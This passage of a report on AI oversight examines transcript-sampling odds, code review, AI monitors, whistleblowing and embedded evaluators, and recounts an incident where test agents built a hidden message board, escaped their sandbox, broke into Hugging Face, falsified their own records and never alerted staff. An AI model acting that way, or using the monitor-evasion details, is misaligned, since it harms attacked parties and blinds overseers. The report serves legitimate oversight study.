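| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Human review of code more than doubled, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. An examiner needs the figures for both reviewed and unreviewed changes, because either one alone could mislead even though it is accurate.

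The company's records show clicks and comments, but not how carefully anyone read a change. Someone who approves a change without comment may have studied it for an hour, and the developer who directed the AI may have read every line. He et al. also found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs but is little evidence about danger signs, because a company reverses a change when something breaks, and in the invented case nothing broke.

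Studies of public code give mixed evidence on how closely people review what AI agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. By its counts, people took part in reviewing about 16%, although some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code.

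These results can all be true, because people may skip many AI-written changes and argue at length about the rest. Counting comments can also mislead, since *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments it examined. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarizes a study which found that when people do take part, they often steer the agent rather than review its code independently. Someone who steers an agent may see a lot of what it does, but she also wants the task finished.

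### The chance that someone reads the right transcript

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a month and people read 1,000 of them, chosen at random. They therefore read 0.1%. If k transcripts contain a danger sign and people read a fraction f of all transcripts, the chance that somebody reads at least one of the k is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The chance is about 10% if the million transcripts include 100 of this kind, and about 50% if they include 700. All these figures are invented, but the relationship holds for any random sample that is small compared with the total.

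| Transcripts that contain the sign | People read 0.1% | People read 1% | People read 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 700 | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At 15 minutes per transcript, reading 1,000 transcripts a month takes 250 hours, which is full-time work for between one and two people. Reading 3%, or 30,000, would take about 47 people. A company may be right that it cannot afford this, but it should then accept that random reading will probably miss a sign that appears in only a few transcripts.

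Suppose the agents now produce three million transcripts a month, and people still read 1,000. If the sign is a habit of the model that appears in one transcript in 10,000, there will be 300 examples instead of 100. The chance of reading one stays at about 10%, because each transcript people read is as likely as before to contain it. If the sign is a single incident that left traces in 100 transcripts, the chance falls to about 3%. An examiner should therefore ask for both the total number of transcripts people read, which matters for detecting habits, and the share they read, which matters for detecting one-off incidents.

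The calculation overestimates the chance of detection if related transcripts are selected together. Suppose a company picks 0.1% of its experiments at random and has someone read every transcript from those. If all 100 examples of the sign come from one experiment, the chance that anyone reads them is 0.1%, not 10%. Readers may also miss the sign. If a reader recognizes it only 30% of the time, the chance of detecting it when 700 transcripts contain it falls from about 50% to 19%.

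Random reading also creates very few witnesses. If 700 transcripts contain the sign, people will read 0.7 of them on average. Suppose a different person reads each one, always recognizes the sign, and has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of an outside warning is then about 0.7%, compared with 26% for 30 witnesses.

Choosing the right transcripts helps far more than reading slightly more of them. Suppose 10,000 of the million transcripts come from tests in which something blocked the agent, and the company devotes half its reading to them. People then read 5% of that group, and if it contains all 100 examples, someone will almost certainly read at least one. If the examples are all elsewhere, the chance of reading one falls to about 5%. So it makes sense to keep some reading random, in case the company has guessed wrong about where to look.

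AI monitors can also choose what people read. Mint reports that Anthropic's system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Those cases are not a random sample, so people's chance of seeing a warning sign depends on how well the monitor picks them. Anthropic employees also read other transcripts for their work, so they see more than these 50 a week.

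### Whether headcounts and stored transcripts answer the worry

There would be less reason to worry about losing witnesses if developers were still hiring researchers. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether it is, because it gives the ratio of agent work to human work but not the number of researchers. That ratio would rise if agents did more work or if there were fewer people. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

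At the software company He and colleagues studied, output per developer doubled while total output tripled, which implies that the number of active developers grew by about half. So delegation does not always shrink the workforce, although this evidence covers only ten months at a growing company. *When AI builds itself* includes a possible future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organizations of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. None of these figures shows that a frontier developer has fewer researchers than before.

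The number of people who see each project can fall even when total headcount stays the same. Suppose a developer has 3,000 researchers on 30 projects, with 100 people on each. AI agents then let the same 3,000 people run 300 projects, with ten people on each. If everyone on a project can recognize and report its danger signs, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so within a year, the chance of a warning about a sign on any one project falls from 63% to 10%. But if the same sign appears on all 300 projects, as a habit of a widely used model might, all 3,000 people can still see it.

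Agents also do tasks that people would not otherwise have done. In the older Anthropic survey, such tasks made up 27% of the work that employees did with Claude. Nobody did these tasks before, so counting them as lost human attention would exaggerate the effect of automation, although the agents doing them can still do something dangerous.

Stored transcripts are a stronger reason for optimism. A company can search an agent's transcript years later for something that nobody thought important at the time, whereas no investigator can recover a conversation that two employees had in a corridor and forgot. According to The Next Web, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million for closer examination. It then used its own models, along with tools for studying their internal workings, to reconstruct what had happened.

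The records also seem to have survived so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases of agents misbehaving, and no agent in those cases took effective steps to erase the evidence from its transcript or other logs. An agent that succeeded would be less likely to appear on the list, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. But it suggests that ordinary searches would catch a good deal of misbehavior.

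The main problem is how long it can take to find an incident. Anthropic did not find a January incident until August, and after a delay that long, a developer may already have released the model. Someone must also know what to look for and have a reason to search, and a passed test does not give them that reason.

### What an examiner should request

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic will publish its automation measures regularly, which will help outsiders follow how much it delegates. They would still not know how much people read. An examiner should ask for these figures for each of the last four quarters, with the same definitions throughout:

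1. The number of people who work on each project, the number who worked on it before agents took over part of the work, and the number of agents they direct.
2. The number of agent transcripts from each project, how many a person opened and how many a person read beyond the summary. The company may have to estimate the last of these by asking a sample of staff.
3. How the company chose the transcripts that people read, with separate totals for random choice, requests by staff and alerts from AI monitors.
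4. The share of code changes that a person approved, the share on which a person commented, and the number that no person reviewed.
5. How often people step in during agents' tasks, and how often someone reads the transcript of a task that succeeded without help.
6. How long the company keeps full transcripts, who can search them, and who can delete them.
7. The results of a planted test, in which the company mixes transcripts with known problems into the ordinary ones and records how many people find.

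"Review" needs a clear definition because a company could say that people review all its agents' work when they only read the closing summaries. The planted test is a good way to check this claim. If the company hides 20 transcripts like the one with the disabled permission check and its staff find one, the examiner can roughly estimate how often staff both see a problem and recognize it, although 20 transcripts are too few for a precise rate. Staff should not know when the test is running, or they may look harder than usual.

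The examiner should also compare the answers with the records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access to systems and data comparable to that of its employees. An evaluator with that access could pick 100 transcripts at random and check the logs to see how many a person had opened. If the company says that people read 10% of transcripts and the logs show that they opened one of the 100, the evaluator should ask how the company arrived at its figure.

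## How to judge whether AI monitors can replace human witnesses

An AI monitor can read every transcript a developer's agents produce, at any hour and without tiring, whereas people can read only a small share. It could compare the transcript of the agent that switched off a permission check with the agent's false summary and alert an engineer within minutes. A company with five people and a good monitor might therefore find more signs of danger than one with 300 people reading transcripts at random.

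Some evidence supports this hope. OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that the system reviews each conversation within 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI says the system flagged every conversation that employees had reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. But this comparison covers only behaviour that employees noticed, so it would not reveal a deception that both the staff and the monitor missed.

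A human witness can also do more than notice a danger sign. She can report it to someone inside or outside the company. Most monitors notice signs and alert staff, and people decide what happens next. That may be enough if the company wants to fix the problem, but if its managers would rather release the model on time, the alert can be closed without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

### How people found out about the Hugging Face attack

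The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case because two detailed accounts of it appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and why. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote it.

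OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving each agent a practice program to break into. It intended them to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They misused an internal service that supplied them with software, first to leave each other messages and then to get online.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
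|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet | An internal team, around 26 May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the software service, and they take it offline | Incident responders, but their leaders were unaware of the message board |
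| 7–8 July | The tests restart, and agents set up a new message board and get online again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have broken into its own systems | Incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
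| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |

OpenAI had recorded the evidence, but nobody had looked for it. The company kept transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and it could still recover 1.2 million entries from the message board. Its staff later searched millions of older training records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the main model.

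OpenAI was much worse at seeing the evidence in time. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, because it thought these were the riskiest activities. The monitors were "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" (inference means running a trained model). The attack came from a test that the monitors apparently did not cover. OpenAI already offered customers a tool in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions. When the company tried this tool on records of the attack, it found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

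Better detection would not have solved the problem on 27 June. The alert had already led staff to discover that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff decided the test did not need to stop, two weeks before the break-in. Another team had seen similar behaviour in May, and in July the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board. Evidence stayed divided in much the same way at General Motors, which had no formal compartments.

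OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but it has not explained why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for including no reasoning by employees and almost none by the models in their own words. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the staff misunderstood the danger or understood it and felt unable to interrupt the work.

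The discovery on 20 July depended partly on luck. The alert the day before concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already identified some of the same credentials as stolen and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had not been investigating too, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

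The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. No monitor or OpenAI employee is known to have warned anyone outside the company before then. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, there would have been no outside victim to announce the attack.

### Whether any agent tried to alert a person

Agents can also notice what other agents are doing, but they may join in instead of raising the alarm. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined quickly.

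Many of the agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher asking for access to his data.

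None of the agents is known to have tried to alert a person. The investigators used an AI model to search all of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts for any sign that an agent had tried or considered this. The search returned ten passages, of which three to six were genuine. In each of those, an agent briefly considered reporting what it had seen but did not do so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

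The search could have missed a case, and the transcripts lacked a little under a tenth of the agents' activity on the board. But a few missed attempts would not change the conclusion much, because hundreds of agents saw the attack, many understood that it was wrong, and nobody at OpenAI heard about it from them.

The large number of agents gave little protection because they were so alike. About 95% were copies of one model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If training leaves a model inclined to go along with its peers, nearly every copy will do so. An auditor should treat 1,200 copies of two models as closer to two observers than 1,200.

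OpenAI had not asked these agents to watch each other and had apparently given them no obvious way to call for help. A model whose only job is to look for misconduct, or an agent with a simple way to alert staff, might do better. The incident is a good reason not to rely on working agents to police each other, but it is weaker evidence about dedicated monitors.

The agents' behaviour also suggests where a monitor should look most closely. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A reader with time for only a fifth of the transcripts would have done well to start with these.

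### What three outside investigators could see

Three outsiders became witnesses through the independent investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August, and talked in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. They published six weeks after the attack ended.

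The investigators needed all three visits. They first had about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that OpenAI had selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators estimated that this set held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own larger check put the share at roughly 30%. On the third visit, they received a nearly complete set, which OpenAI had assembled with a simple search that the investigators could check. They learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their own records. They would have missed this if they had left after the two days originally planned.

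About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false entry about what the agent had done. Those the investigators found were small, easily recognized experiments. The agents were trying to fool an automated marking system, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and showed little interest in fooling people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

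OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These reports are hard to reconcile, though they could both be right if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. An examiner should ask which record a monitor reads and whether the agent can alter it.

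The investigators could not read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to finish a transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

This model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, which a later search for tampering found. The investigators caught no outright lies, but said they were not confident they would have noticed one. They also thought they could not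 have done the work in the time available without AI help.

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators had selected more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote only 30, so they paraphrased others. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

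The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how well the company's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated the incident. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of the decision of 27 June.

### OpenAI's new monitoring system

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expanded its monitoring. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that monitors would cover every use of its coming model Astra as an agent, including training and testing. The company described the wider system on 18 August. It works in stages:

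1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a word or part of a word. They are cheap enough to run all the time.
2. When a detector picks up something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
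3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of picking up the problem.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule addresses what went wrong in June, when the on-call staff found that the alert was real and let the test continue anyway. Under the new rule, only proof of a false alarm would justify continuing. An agent could still work for up to an hour after the detectors first react, plus however long the detectors take to react.

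OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during tests or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That gives a team in a hurry a reason to argue that its runs are low-risk and need no monitoring, so an examiner should check whether coverage shrinks before a deadline.

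OpenAI claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats such detection as a second layer of defence, behind training that should stop models from misbehaving.

The design alerts more insiders, but none of its steps notifies a regulator, an independent examiner or any company the agents may be attacking. The law may not require such notice either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the damage.

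More insiders help, because each person who reads and understands an alert could become a witness. Suppose a monitor covers 80% of a company's runs, catches 90% of the danger signs in them, and the people it pages recognize 70% of what it catches. The chance that a given sign reaches people who understand it is about 50%. If the monitor pages 15 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting a sign they understand outside the company within a year, the overall chance of an outside warning is about 7%. The table changes one part of this invented example at a time.

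| Change | Sign reaches people who understand it | Outside warning within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7% |
| The monitor covers every run and misses nothing | 70% | 10% |
| Each person has a 2% chance of reporting | 50% | 13% |
| An outsider with a 95% chance of reporting gets the same alerts | 50% | 48% |

A perfect monitor raises the chance of a report by only three percentage points, because it finds problems without making people more willing to report them. A company therefore shouldn't count it as a replacement for 200 witnesses, though it may still prevent a disaster if the company acts on its alerts.

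### Whether an AI system should report outside its company

One way to close the gap would be to let the AI system contact the regulator itself. It has no career to lose, can attach the transcript, and may be the only observer that has read the whole record. If it reported every serious sign of danger it found, the number of employees willing to report it would matter much less.

The leading developers have told their models not to act as whistleblowers. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model, for now, to more or less rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorization. Anthropic's reasons were that the model's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may use reporting channels that someone with the right authority has approved.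 The constitution also asks it to report dangerous behaviour by itself or other AI systems to the people it works for, even if they have not asked. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, said that a model must not make itself an enforcer of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

In tests, AI models have sometimes reported people for apparent misconduct. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which users appeared to be committing serious crimes. If the testers gave the model control of a computer and told it to act boldly, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out or emailing journalists and the police. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of staged cases and found that models from different developers varied widely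 in how often they reported misconduct. Models reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and more often when their instructions urged them to act morally.

The agents that reported nothing in July 2026 fit that pattern, since they were occupied with long technical tasks. A small change in the instructions can apparently turn a model that reports readily into one that never does. That makes it hard to assign any model a stable probability of reporting, and a company that didn't want its models to report could probably prevent it.

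False alarms would be a serious problem even with a good monitor. Suppose it reads a million transcripts a month, 100 of which contain a danger sign. It catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts. A regulator would receive about 1,090 reports a month, about 1,000 of them false, and its staff would soon stop reading them carefully. A second check that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones would leave 81 real reports and ten false ones. The regulator could handle that number, but if the company ran the second check, it could withhold reports from the regulator.

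People could also trick an AI system into making a false report. Someone who wanted to damage a rival or get a colleague fired could plant forged documents where the model would read them. The Hugging Face case shows how readily agents act on messages from strangers. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys to guard against impersonation on the board. Someone could also suppress a true report by persuading a monitor that a real danger was part of an authorized test.

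The hardest objection is that the developer trains the monitor, chooses what it looks for, sets the threshold for an alert and can switch it off. OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the hacking tests because it wanted to measure what the models could really do. That reason was legitimate, but a manager with something to hide could give the same one. Putting outsiders in charge of the monitor would remove this problem, but it would also give them, or anyone who hacked them, a view of the company's most valuable secrets.

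Because of these objections, a model should not yet decide by itself whom to tell. The objections are much weaker against a fixed rule that sends certain alerts to a particular outsider as well as to staff, because people would agree in advance which alerts qualify and who may read them. The model would still have to notice the warning sign, but it would not have to judge whether outsiders should know.

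### When to give a company credit for its monitor

An examiner can credit a monitor with helping people see danger signs if the monitor meets four conditions. The table compares these conditions with what OpenAI disclosed on 18 August about its system.

| Condition | What to ask for | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of all runs in which agents used tools, matched against the monitor's logs | The kinds of run that require monitoring, but not the share of all runs |
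| Tested miss rate | Results of tests with planted danger signs, separately for each kind of sign | No miss rate |
| Independence | The records the monitor reads, the model it uses, and who can change or disable it | Detectors read internal activity as well as reasoning, but the announcement does not name the models that investigate |
| A named reader | The person who must read each alert, a deputy, and the time each alert was opened | Three teams, but no named people |

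To check coverage, the examiner should start from the company's bills for computing power or its job-scheduling records, because the monitor's own logs will not include runs it did not cover. She should look first at tests, unreleased models and anything for which the company switched off safeguards, all three of which were involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Measuring a monitor's miss rate takes more planted cases than companies may expect. If a monitor catches all 20 deceptive transcripts that an examiner hides among real ones, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses no more than about 1% would require it to catch 300 out of 300. The result also applies only to the kind of sign that the examiner planted. A monitor that reliably finds stolen passwords may do badly at catching an agent that disables a check, restores it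 and leaves this out of its summary.

A monitor can be more or less independent of the agent it watches. At a minimum, the agent should not be able to edit the record that the monitor reads. Relying on the agent's written reasoning alone is also risky. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI told reporters that it trains its models in ways meant to keep them from learning to lie in their reasoning. Using a different model as the monitor helps somewhat, although two models from one company may share blind spots. The examiner can test for this by planting transcripts in which an agent from the same model family as the monitor gives a plausible excuse for what it did.

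Each alert needs a named reader because, when an alert goes to three teams, each may assume another has dealt with it. The company should be able to say who had to read a given alert, when they opened it, whether they looked at the transcript or only the monitor's summary, and what they decided. The reader needs the authority to stop a run and should not also be responsible for finishing it on time. If the company cannot name the reader, the examiner should count no witness for that alert, however quickly the monitor sent it.

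## How to keep enough people informed without giving up security

If too few people know enough to warn of danger, a company can inform more people, but each of them might leak or sell something valuable. The company can limit that risk by deciding separately who may see each kind of information. People who might warn of danger need test results, accounts of incidents and the knowledge that a stronger internal model exists. They usually don't need what a thief would want, such as the model's weights, the algorithms behind them, or working instructions for breaking into a computer.

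In the hypothetical case, the company could tell all 3,000 staff that the agent disabled a permission check and concealed it, without revealing how to build the agent.

### Which facts to protect and which to share

| Subject | What to keep within a small group | What many people can know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Weights and design | That it exists, when staff began using it, and how it compares with public models |
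| Training | Algorithms and recipes | Whether the training data included the safety tests |
| Hacking tests | Working exploits and unrepaired flaws | The score, and whether anyone has warned the owners of the flawed software |
| An incident | Passwords, customers' data and victims' weak points | What the agent did, who noticed and how long that took |
| AI monitors | The exact rules that trigger an alert | Which runs they cover |

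The last row follows a distinction that Charnock and colleagues make. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well usually doesn't expose a weakness, but describing the company's monitors in detail could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get past them.

This division fails when the result itself must stay secret. A rival that learns that a method works no longer has to find out for itself whether the method is worth trying. Charnock and colleagues warn that even disclosing the share of computing power a company gives to its internal models could push competitors to automate their own research faster. Attackers can also use a high hacking score to choose which model to steal. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, the name of the software may be enough for a skilled attacker to work out where to look.

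Sometimes the way a model was trained is itself the sign of danger. If a company accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, nobody can explain the problem without describing part of the training. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the labs' past dealings, who said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

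In such cases a company can still give less detail, tell fewer people or wait. Charnock and colleagues suggest first telling auditors and regulators which family a new model belongs to, then telling the public after a short delay. The delay has to end while a warning could still help.

Companies can also redact more than security requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had a Claude model review the company's own risk report. According to the review, Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, although it could have published a version without the sensitive details. A Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing Anthropic's claims about Claude, but this criticism went against its developer, and Anthropic called it fair.

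### Telling more people inside the company

The smallest step is to give safety staff access to every major project's secrets before testing starts. If 40 people know a training recipe and each has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak is about 33%. Adding three safety researchers raises it to about 35% and gives the project three people whose job is to look for danger. On a project of only three people, the same step would double the risk from about 3% to 6%, so the security argument against adding people is stronger for very small groups.

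Stix and colleagues would give this work to two permanent bodies, a team that supervises internal use day to day and a board that oversees the decisions. Permanent bodies make it harder for a project leader to keep safety staff out. They can still achieve little if the company assigns one researcher to 30 projects, which leaves her just over an hour a week for each, or has her report to the person who has to meet the release date.

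A company can go further and send incident and test reports to all staff. Suppose 300 employees read the notice about the disabled check and understand what it implies. They have seen only a notice, so they are not yet witnesses. But if the notice includes the transcript's reference number and staff may ask to read the original, the company could end up with 50 witnesses instead of five. If each witness has a 1% chance of reporting within a year, the chance of an outside warning rises from 5% to about 40%.

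Notices can also help staff connect evidence held by different people. Engineers who find a model very good at hacking would learn that it had done badly in the official test, and some would ask why. A leak is also hard to trace when 3,000 people have received the notice.

The company should assume that any notice sent to thousands of people will reach a newspaper, so it should leave out exploits and passwords. But managers who expect a leak may be tempted to write notices with no useful information, such as "an anomaly occurred and the team resolved it". An examiner can compare a quarter's notices with the company's incident log to see which incidents are missing, how late the others were reported, and whether a reader could tell what the model did.

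The third internal measure is to require people to read a random sample of agent transcripts. One or two full-time specialists could read 1,000 a month, or 200 employees could read five each, which would take each of them about 75 minutes. The specialists would probably recognize more warning signs, while the larger group would include people who know what a particular permission check is for. A company could use both approaches.

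Transcripts contain code, and sometimes passwords and customers' data. Software can blank out most passwords before anyone reads them, and assigning transcripts at random gives some protection because a dishonest employee cannot choose which ones she gets. But with random assignment, usually only one person will see a rare warning sign. The company should therefore require anyone who finds something worrying to show it to two people on other teams, who can check her interpretation and will then have seen the evidence themselves.

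This measure is meaningless if the company removes its most secret projects before drawing the sample. An examiner can check for this by comparing the list of transcripts eligible for sampling with the records of which jobs ran on the company's computers.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried out these promises very differently.

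The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already ran a joint business group. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard that a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

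The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, goes much further. Six METR employees have Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic said it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it had sought.

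Anthropic is building three levels of access for embedded evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this lowest level of access while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. When Anthropic tells an examiner that it has embedded evaluators, the examiner should ask how many are at each level.

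OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. The table compares the METR arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are clearest.

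| Evaluator | People and time | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
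| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; number of people not announced | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Findings about released models only |

METR also has a role at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this role is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi compared Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomed the four pilots but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

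The rules on publication matter as much as access. Suppose a Transluce evaluator finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers. She could not publish this under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but Transluce would give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. For this sign, an examiner should count her as able to warn the board but not the public.

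Interviews have limits too. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them without its approval. A frightened employee could hardly use that channel, since OpenAI would learn who she was before she had explained her concern. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

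OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has a fair reason to screen visitors, because AI companies face espionage. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information with outside collaborators, called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are in dispute with the company, but Transluce makes the same point about its own pilot, calling its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

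Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because outsiders can then use a refusal as evidence, even if the underlying record stays secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain limits on access as essential.

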